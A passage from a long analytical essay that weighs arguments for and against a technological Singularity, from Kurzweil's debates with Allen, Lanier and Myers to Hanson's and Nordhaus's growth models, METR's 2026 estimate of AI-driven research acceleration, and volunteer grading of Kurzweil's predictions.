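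Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written partly to answer such criticisms. On software, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. So software can improve faster than hardware. But such planning problems have an exact definition and a correct answer, and nobody had an equally clear definition of general intelligence to work towards.

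He also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He said engineers would learn how types of neurons and functional modules work, then use those methods in AI. Eleven years earlier, he had described a scenario that required less understanding. In Kurzweil (2000), engineers scan his brain and recreate it in a machine in 2035, understanding the local processes but not necessarily the whole.

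Some of his supporters preferred the earlier version. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) objects that a simulation can reproduce the brain's large-scale activity without revealing what any of the signals mean, and that it relies on outdated and incomplete models. If such a simulation failed to think, its builders would have little idea what to fix.

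The genome project, Kurzweil's favorite example of fast progress, does not answer this objection. Steven Novella, a neurologist, points out in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that the last tenth of the genome was no harder to decode than the first. The brain is different because learning more about it reveals further levels of complexity.

### Lanier on software

Jaron Lanier raised the software problem more than a decade before Allen and Greaves. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programs had hardly improved while computers got much faster. He thought there might even be a reverse Moore's law, with software becoming slower and more bloated until it used up each gain in hardware.

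Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Around 1990 it took an hour, but by 2000, on a far faster machine, it had to run overnight. One reason was that the work required for many tasks grows faster than the amount of data. If 100 times as many files need 10,000 times as much work, a processor 100 times faster will take 100 times as long. Another was that the capacity of disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them. Large programs also accumulate old code that nobody dares to replace. Above all, Lanier thought, software is brittle, because one wrong character can stop a program even though the world it deals with is full of approximations.

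He doubted that a neural network might grow large enough to have a flash of insight and rewrite its own operating system, because in every case he knew of, "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". For example, germs evolve resistance to a drug quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

In *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply published by Edge, Kurzweil points to the brain. Its connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet people recognize faces and follow speech in real time. Efficient methods for these tasks must therefore exist, even if the usual algorithms scale badly. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the problem insoluble, but it doesn't show engineers how to find those methods.

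Kurzweil also agreed with part of the criticism. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, his reply to the software entrepreneur, he accepts that expert systems, which follow rules written by hand, are limited. He says that human intelligence depends mainly on recognizing patterns, and that this requires a different approach.

Lanier also raised a more philosophical objection. Turing had assumed that a machine could pass for human only by becoming more intelligent, but it might also pass because the judge had become less intelligent. People already borrowed money they didn't need in order to look good to simple credit-rating programs. Lanier's objection is a fair warning about any test that relies on a person's impression, but it has less force against tests with a checkable result, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid.

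### How much design is in a genome?

Allen and Greaves said that evolution had shaped each brain circuit separately. Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to hold so many designs. He gave Lanier an estimate of about 800 million bytes for the human genome, or only 23 million with the repetition removed, which is less than Microsoft Word. He also estimated that describing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take a million times more information than the genome contains.

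That estimate is about right for the uncompressed genome. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take about 460 trillion bytes, nearly 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome therefore can't specify each connection. Kurzweil concluded that it specifies procedures that start with a good deal of randomness and let experience organize the result. He also concluded that the initial design is "not extreme in its complexity".

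Kurzweil repeated the argument at a conference in 2010. In a blog post that Gizmodo republished, the developmental biologist P. Z. Myers called its premise, that the genome contains the brain's design, "utterly false". Myers wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and the conditions for using them, and that the brain takes shape as cells interact with one another and with their surroundings. He added that biologists understood only a tiny fraction of those interactions, so anyone starting from the genome would have to simulate all of development.

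Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome, and was using it only to set an upper limit on how complex the brain's design could be. Myers rejected that as well. He compared the argument to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that operating systems, games and Microsoft Word must all be that simple (*Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Freethought Blogs, 2010).

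The comparison works because programmers add information after the processor leaves the factory. Experience likewise adds information to a brain, so the genome doesn't limit what an adult brain contains. It is less clear that development before birth adds much information. A cell's chemistry does an enormous amount of work to carry out the genome's instructions, but that is different from supplying new ones. A newborn's brain could therefore have a fairly short description even though nobody could work out the brain from the DNA.

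Even if Kurzweil is right about the description, engineers won't necessarily find it soon. A program of 23 million bytes is one of 2^(184 million) possible programs of that length, and evolution took billions of years to arrive at this one. The size of the genome is a good reason to think that the design of a mind is not endlessly complicated, but it is little evidence of when anyone will have one.

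### Hofstadter's change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was an unusual critic of Kurzweil because he agreed that machines could in principle think. He had argued since *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that thinking consists of patterns, which something other than neurons could produce. But he believed those patterns were so deep that machines would not match them for a very long time. In the same book he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

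In a 2007 interview with American Scientist, Hofstadter said that the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec mixed good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was hard to separate them. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023, he said that he had assumed machines were hundreds of years from rivaling people, but now thought they might soon leave humanity behind. He said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he found this terrifying.

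The change was more gradual than it sounded. His former student Melanie Mitchell wrote in 2019 that he had already been frightened at a meeting at Google in 2014. He feared then that human creativity might turn out to be shallow, and that a handful of tricks could reproduce it. Even after the change, he did not admire everything the machines produced. In The Atlantic in July 2023, he dismissed an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice as nothing like him.

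Hofstadter's reversal is evidence against his old timetable, since he had thought hard about minds for half a century and still did not expect what happened. But he offered no new argument about what machines would do after matching people, so his reversal isn't evidence for an intelligence explosion.

### Could a machine keep improving itself?

Good's intelligence explosion requires each machine to design a better one without the gains running out. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, doubts that the gains would last. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he gives an example in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next step would bring a 19 percent gain and later steps even less, so the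 series would only double the first AI's intelligence. In an earlier version of the example, which the essayist Gwern quotes, the successor was only 70 percent as intelligent as its designer.

Naam's later figures follow if every AI gets as much time as the original team and starts from scratch. But engineers usually build on the previous design. If each generation of AI does the same, the ceiling disappears, and growth depends on how fast the work gets harder and how fast the capacity to do it grows. In the table, the total work needed to reach a given intelligence is a power of that intelligence. In the last column, doubling intelligence also doubles the number of copies that can work on the problem, so research capacity quadruples.

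| Work needed to reach intelligence x | Research capacity grows with x | Research capacity grows with x² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | exponential | hyperbolic |
| x^1.5 | as the square of time | hyperbolic |
| x² (Naam's case) | linear | exponential |
| x³ | as the square root of time | linear |

Naam is right that his square law produces no takeoff if intelligence is all that grows. But software is easy to copy, and a company whose AI earns money can buy more computers, so the last column may be closer to the truth. Nobody has measured either exponent well enough to say which cell describes the real world. (Economists have tried to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find, which bears on the first.)

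"The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2016), by the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, collects several further objections. Walsh argues that machines could surpass people without this leading to runaway growth. He repeats Vinge's point that a dog thinking faster is still a dog. He adds that human intelligence has no special place on the scale, so nothing in particular need happen when machines pass it. He also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it, and suggests that intelligence may have limits, as the speed of light limits motion.

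Good's argument already answers the point about the human level, because a machine as capable as its designers can take over their work. A better objection is that a machine can be very good at a task without being able to improve itself, as with a superb chess program that cannot write chess programs. This objection matters less for systems that can write software, because writing software is a large part of building AI.

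Walsh also appeals to computational complexity. If a problem needs twice as many steps for each item added, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, and self-improvement doesn't change that. But few useful tasks require a perfect solution to a problem of this kind. A delivery company will do very well with a route within one percent of the shortest, and a small advantage can be enough to win a competition every time.

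In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (Philosophical Studies, 2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, presented the most systematic case against the idea that machines would improve themselves at an accelerating rate for long enough to become vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step in research can hold up all the others, and that chips run into physical limits. Performance also tends to rise much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains.

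Thorstad then examines the two best-known philosophical defenses, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that neither philosopher gives enough evidence for the growth rate his argument needs. He seems right about this, since assuming constant or rising returns means assuming most of what is in dispute.

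Thorstad's evidence from games is weaker because, like Epoch's index, it depends on the scale used. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means the stronger player can expect to score about ten times as much as the weaker one. A steady rise of 400 points per decade is linear in Elo but exponential in that ratio. Thorstad's arguments are a good reason not to expect endless growth, but falling returns can still allow a short burst of very fast progress before growth slows, and that might be enough to change history.

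### What worked after 2020

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a network with 175 billion adjustable numbers that learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers later used more computing power and data, and also trained their models on human judgments and on problems whose answers could be checked. Artificial neural networks began as a loose imitation of neurons, but these advances did not come from copying the brain or require scanning it.

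Meanwhile, brain science advanced at about the pace Allen and Greaves had expected. In April 2025, researchers from Allen's own institute, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton published a map of one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Kurzweil had expected scientists to understand every region of the human brain in detail by about that year.

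So Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience but overestimated how much it mattered. Their argument depends on the claim, quoted in the notes in *Existential risk from AI*, that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can’t create the software that could spark the singularity". Engineers have since built software that writes programs and proves theorems, even though they lack such an understanding of the brain or even of the software itself. Cannon was right that understanding was unnecessary, but he expected scanning to replace it. The lack of a theory has not stopped these methods so far, but whether they can lead to a singularity is still unknown.

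Kurzweil's general claim about hardware held up better than his claim about brains. Large neural networks were impractical until computing was cheap, and then they worked. But Epoch AI estimates that, up to 2024, the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, while the computing that a dollar buys grew by about 30 percent a year. Counted in doublings, lower prices account for about a sixth of the growth in training. Most of the rest came from companies using more chips for longer, which a forecast based on the price of computing would have missed.

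Better software also mattered, but its benefits depended partly on hardware. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments for "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025), Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues found that the improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing used. These findings fit neither side of the 2011 exchange well. Allen and Greaves treated software as a separate obstacle that faster machines would not remove, but faster machines made the transformer worthwhile. Much of the gain also came from that one invention rather than from the steady improvement Kurzweil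 expected.

Lanier's argument about brittle software fits the programs he knew better than the ones that followed. The idea he doubted most, a growing neural network, was the one that worked. Trained networks tolerate misspellings, vague instructions and noisy pictures because they rely on statistics, which he said suit the world better. They can still fail in strange ways, and the programs around them are as brittle as before.

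Language models support a point from each side of the genome dispute. A few hundred lines of code can define a model whose trained parameters fill hundreds of billions of bytes, which fits Kurzweil's claim that a short design can produce something very complex. But most of that information comes from the training data, so Myers was also right that measuring the design does not measure the result.

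The evidence on diminishing returns is mixed. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that ten times as much computing reduced a language model's prediction error by only about 11 percent, the kind of slow gain Thorstad describes. Yet METR's time horizons rose exponentially. Small gains in reliability can greatly extend the tasks a system can complete, because a long task gives it many chances to fail. A system with a one percent chance of failing at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and halving the failure rate doubles that to 138. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of work.

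AI has begun to help improve itself, but how much it helps is hard to judge. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had found a way to speed up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by one percent. AI companies have since given their models much more of the work of building the next ones, so that figure is probably out of date. If the feedback were already strong enough for an intelligence explosion, each round of progress should take less time than the one before. Epoch's index instead rose at a steady rate from September 2024 to September 2026. That doesn't settle the matter, because companies were also spending more each year, and stronger feedback could have been offsetting research that was getting harder.

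## Does the economic record look like the approach to a Singularity?

Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth but did not quantify it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, did so by measuring how long the world economy took to double before and after past upheavals, and asking what another one of the same size would look like.

### Hanson's growth eras

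In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to an estimate of world output over two million years. He found that three eras of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit the estimate well. Each era multiplied world output by a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes Hanson's doubling times as 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

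By these figures, the economy grew 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and 144 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next era speeds growth up by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 9 to 16 days. The date of the next era is estimated from how much output grew in earlier ones, which implies that a new era is due once industry has multiplied output by a few hundred. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

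"Weakly" is the right word, because the extrapolation rests on only two ratios. Hanson's fitted curve was heading towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, which would take growth of nearly 12 percent a year. The world economy has never doubled that fast. Its actual growth this century has been about 3 percent a year, a doubling every 23 years. With a doubling time of 15 years, which Hanson used elsewhere, industry is only 61 times faster than farming, and the next era's doubling time becomes three weeks to three months.

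Hanson's own forecasts varied even more, with two from the same week of June 1998 differing by about a century. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email of 5 June, he wrote that a faster era might begin within fifty years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay dated 1 June, puts the change about a century and a half away. There he argues from investment instead of from the sequence of eras. People's preference for having things sooner now limits how much they invest, whereas in a fast-growing economy the only limit would be the world's wealth.

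The early data are thin too. Hanson relied mainly on a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had joined modern output figures to older estimates of population. The growth figure for the hunting era is therefore based mostly on guesses about how many people were alive.

The same history also fits a single accelerating curve. Open Philanthropy's essay on long-run growth traces this approach from von Foerster's hyperbola to the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 applied it to a million years of population figures. The slower growth of recent decades breaks this pattern, or at least interrupts it, though the essay points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. The slowdown is consistent with Hanson's model, in which growth comes in eras and is normally steady until the next jump. But if that model is right, there would be almost no warning of a jump in the output figures.

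### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, looked for a kind of Singularity that could be detected in advance. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), first circulated in 2015, he asks what would happen to an economy in which computers and software gradually replace other inputs, including workers.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch from one input to another when relative prices change. If the price of computing halves relative to wages and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 2.4 times as much computing per worker and spend 19 percent more on it relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls by 13 percent.

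Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labor force, and technical change that makes capital 10 percent more effective each year. Growth keeps accelerating even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital makes up a growing share of the economy. The table gives a simpler version, in which effective capital grows by 10 percent a year and initially earns a third of all income. It leaves out the extra capital that a richer economy would buy, which would make the left-hand case accelerate faster.

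| Year | Elasticity 1.25: capital's share | Output growth | Elasticity 0.8: capital's share | Output growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 3.2% | 33% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 47% | 4.6% | 20% | 1.9% |
| 60 | 61% | 6.0% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 77% | 7.6% | 4% | 0.4% |

Nordhaus derived six tests from his model. As a Singularity approaches, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, capital should become much cheaper and more plentiful relative to output, capital should take a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the 2015 version of his paper, Hanson reports that the evidence contradicted four of the six. Productivity growth, for instance, was slowing. The two shares were rising, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels the model requires. A forum summary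 of the later version, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, gives the conclusion as "not before 2100".

These tests are much better than a list of milestones because they could have supported a Singularity or counted against it, and they mostly counted against it. But the early stages would be hard to detect. In the table's accelerating economy, growth rises by less than half a percentage point in the first decade, which a recession or a change in oil prices could easily hide. The data also end before commercially useful language models were available. The tests cover only one route to a Singularity. If AI systems began to improve one another rapidly inside a few companies, national accounts would show little until those companies sold the results.

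Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has published the opposite case. If machines can substitute very well for workers, standard growth models usually predict explosive growth, because more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replies that such results, like those of Kurzweil's model of computing, hold only under exact assumptions, because even slightly falling returns to capital would eventually slow growth. A burst of very fast growth could still come first, as Thorstad's argument about AI also allows.

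### Quiggin's parcel

The Australian economist John Quiggin had made a similar argument much earlier, in a review of Kurzweil that he posted in draft in October 2005. He republished it in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) in October 2026 because economists were again arguing about AI and growth.

Quiggin thought that computing and communications had improved at an unprecedented rate, while technical change elsewhere had "slowed to a crawl". His copy of *The Singularity Is Near* took six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a delivery by steamship. In that time, anyone with an internet connection could have downloaded many books for a few cents. He added that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier to do the same errands, and that biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with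 penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

Kurzweil's point that communication can replace travel soon applied to Quiggin's parcel, since a reader can now download the book in seconds. Video calls have replaced only some commuting. Quiggin's second argument is about whether computing will come to make up most of the economy.

That argument uses the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), Quiggin asks what the elasticity is for computing as a whole. If it is above one, purchases rise by more than the price falls, and computing takes a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper; if it is below one, the share shrinks, as it did for food. After the price halves ten times, spending is 5.7 times as high with an elasticity of 1.25, but a quarter as high with an elasticity of 0.8.

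A sector's contribution to economic growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own rate of improvement. An industry that improves by 40 percent a year adds two percentage points to growth if it makes up 5 percent of the economy, and 20 points if it makes up half. Lanier had said that exponential improvement in chips need not bring exponential social change. Quiggin's argument implies that whether he is right depends on how much of the economy the fast-improving sectors make up. Quiggin noted that around 1990, productivity growth in communications had jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent for anything people could send digitally. He thought a few years of such growth across the whole economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

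On his blog, Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of demand among some of the heaviest users of coding agents. The median OpenAI researcher's use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. At 250 working days a year, that is $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. Demand inside one AI company doesn't represent demand across the economy, and much of the increase probably reflects better models rather than cheaper ones.

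### The price of an idea

Keeping technology improving at the same rate may take more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared how fast technologies improved with how many people were working on them. Chips were their most striking example. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, or growing about 35 percent a year compounded continuously, but the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. The amount of research that produced 35 percentage points of growth in 1971 therefore produced fewer than two in 2014, which means research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

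With a constant number of researchers, the industry would have used up the easy ideas more slowly. If the difficulty of improving chips depends on how far they have already come, chips would still have improved by about 9 percent a year in 2014, rather than 2 percent.

Critics of the Singularity rightly cite this work as evidence of diminishing returns, but the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. The number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times over the period while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling required only about 14 percent more research than the last. If each new generation of machines added more than 14 percent to the effective research effort, the doublings would speed up. For the American economy as a whole, the same paper implies that each doubling of productivity requires nearly nine times as much research as the last, and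 no plausible feedback would be enough to make those doublings speed up.

What matters for an intelligence explosion is where AI research falls between these two cases.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists took up this question in "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" (2026). In a summary published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill say they avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some writers use it for any feedback from AI to its own development and others for a fully autonomous loop. They ask instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

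Cunningham and Whitfill's models break the loop into separate effects. The least certain is how much a more capable model increases the rate at which researchers find better algorithms. An acceleration could fade because data, computing power or experiments run short, or because AI becomes good at research without becoming equally good at other things. Cunningham and Whitfill do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates a very loose first draft.

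In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a post from September 2026, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each gain in capability now sets off further gains a tenth to a fifth as large, so an initial gain of 10 points grows to 11 to 12.5. In a later post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running many copies in parallel helps much less with hard problems than forecasters assume.

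Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86 percent of the time. Their success rate fell to 80 percent at a task length of about 15 minutes, whereas Naam would have expected about four hours based on benchmark scores. July's result was no better than the average for the year so far. He also cites an Anthropic chart in which Claude works with people on, or leads, more than 90 percent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

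The gap between 15 minutes and four hours is large enough to matter, but Naam admits that the two figures are not directly comparable. Researchers also tend to give better models harder work. If they did this during those seven months, the success rate could have stayed flat while the models improved. The data end in July, just before the steep rise in spending that Willison describes.

Anthropic, however, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. The proviso is a big assumption, because people who can get code with almost no effort will ask for code they would not have bothered to write.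 *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a related problem, comparing an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that picks the low apples. Counting the apples it picks overstates its help, because people could have reached most of them easily.

Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on one in a risk report, citing the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. By October, Anthropic employees were estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this estimate little weight too.

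The strongest evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR examined scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including those of three unreleased models. The scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

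Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The public version of the index has shown no comparable jump since 2024. The difference may be due to the unreleased models or to Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

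In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith lists among Naam's main arguments the claim that AI progress has not accelerated at all. METR's report counts against that claim, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the year to October 2026. If the pace now doubles with each additional two years' worth, the next two years' worth will take six months, the two after that will take three, and progress will become infinite by October 2027. If the pace stays where it is, every two years' worth will take a year. A single speed-up is consistent with both possibilities. Cotra (2026) describes the first in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

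Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is that overall capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and that AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the report, thinks the company already has. The threshold is a sensible trigger for stricter security, but a company could meet it and then stay at twice the old rate for years.

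### What would settle it

Some future results would favor one side clearly:

| Measure | Evidence for a coming break | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of AI progress | Each two years' worth takes less time than the last, several times in a row, while computing and spending grow no faster | The pace levels off at about twice the old rate, or falls back when spending slows |
| Research without human help | On a fixed set of real tasks, the length AI can handle rises from minutes to weeks | It stays at minutes while benchmark scores climb |
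| Computing's share of the economy | It rises by several points a decade, and productivity growth rises with it | It stays flat or falls as computing gets cheaper |
| World output | It grows by more than 10 percent a year for several years | It grows by about 3 percent a year long after AI does most AI research |

The research measures should change first. Smith argues that a new technology usually raises productivity quickly in an industry once it becomes useful enough there, and that this burst ends fairly soon, as it did with electrification. A series of such bursts in different industries could add up to a large change without a sharp acceleration in world output. In that case, AI research might speed up enormously while Nordhaus's tests kept failing for years.

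Hanson's forecasts will take the longest to test. Even the early one allows until about 2048 for the new era to begin, and the one in his paper allows until about 2100, so ordinary growth until then would be consistent with his model. But if output started to double every few weeks, one year's figures would be enough to show it.

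## Which of the dated predictions have come true?

Kurzweil, Garreau and Vinge, unlike Hanson, gave dates that have passed or soon will. Kurzweil made by far the most dated predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements.

Admirers usually sum up this record as 86 percent accurate, a figure Kurzweil calculated himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 correct (78 percent) and 12 "essentially correct" (8 percent), meaning he expected them to come true within a couple of years. He rated 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, called this accuracy "stunning" in an article quoted in *futurist predictions*, a review of forecasters' records.

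### How Kurzweil graded himself

Kurzweil printed the original wording of each prediction next to his grade and his evidence, so readers can check him. Some of the grades are hard to defend. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.)

| Prediction for 2009 | His grade | His evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average household has more than a hundred computers | Essentially correct | An estimate of about 30 per home, plus those in cars |
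| Many flying weapons are the size of small birds, or smaller | Essentially correct | A surveillance drone with a 4.5-foot wingspan, and smaller craft mostly still in development |
| Idle computers on the internet form virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a brain, which he put at 20 petaflops | Correct | The most powerful such network ran at 3.9 petaflops |
| The economy has expanded continuously for ten years, "despite occasional corrections" | Correct | Output grew every year except 2009 |

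The decade in the last row ended with the worst American recession since the 1930s. The phrase "occasional corrections" is broad enough to include that recession and almost any other downturn short of a collapse.

Predictions that come true late are harder to grade. Kurzweil predicted that the best supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops by 2009. The IBM machine he cites reached a little over 1 petaflop, and he expected another to reach 20 in 2012. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil called it essentially correct. Both descriptions can fit when growth is exponential, because a machine nearly twenty times too slow may be only three years late. Kurzweil's description is fairer for someone who wanted to know when such computers would arrive, though the critic's is fairer for someone who needed one in 2009.

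The score also depends on how many predictions a grader finds in the text. Early in 2010, Kurzweil had counted 108 in the same book and judged 102 of them (94 percent) correct or essentially correct. By October he had counted 147. At least five of these were about people buying or renting books, music and films as downloads under various terms, and three more were about virtual touch still being limited. He counted all eight as correct.

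### Safe bets and loopholes

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, thought that many of Kurzweil's successes were less impressive than they looked. His IEEE Spectrum article *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) begins with a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and the surroundings. Rennie argues that if smartphones count as computers that have disappeared, computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke. The BlackBerry phone and the Treo had been on sale since 2002.

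He makes a similar point about Kurzweil's best-known success, the forecast in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that portable computers would give people access to libraries, databases and information services around the world. France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel service since 1981. By 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers, book trains and flirt with strangers.

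Rennie is right that the idea was not original, but Kurzweil still deserves credit for this prediction. The 1987 newspaper article Rennie cites for the French figures also reported that the vision of an electronic society had proved "illusory" in the United States. Kurzweil backed an idea that had disappointed American companies. The number of people worldwide with internet access then grew from about two million in 1990 to 124 million by 2000.

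Rennie's criticism of the loopholes is stronger. When someone challenged the forecast of eyeglasses that project images into the eye, Kurzweil replied that he had not said such displays would be common. He had said that software for translating phone calls would be "commonly used", and he defended that forecast by pointing to apps that had appeared in the last months of 2009. His defenses often relied on his exact words, even though he objected to critics who read him too literally.

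Kurzweil's complaint about his critics is also reasonable. One of them picked seven apparent failures from the whole book, and a list of failures alone can't show how often the predictions succeeded. The remedy is to have other people grade every prediction.

### What happened when other people graded him

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized such a test. He first picked ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 at random and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one that he could not classify. Nine volunteers then graded statements from a list of 172 on a five-point scale from true to false for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013). A second group graded separately through Youtopia, a site for volunteers. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. Forty-six people offered to help, 34 sent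 in grades and 24 graded the whole list.

| Graders | Forecasts for | Predictions | True or mostly true | Partial or undecided | False or mostly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
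| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding in the figures that Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports.)

The volunteers may have been too harsh. Most came through LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and a commenter there pointed out that the volunteers might not know about the newest products. But Kurzweil had a reputation and several companies to protect, and forecasters who grade themselves tend to give themselves high scores. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist judged 66 percent of his own forecasts correct and 22 percent essentially correct, almost the same total as Kurzweil's.

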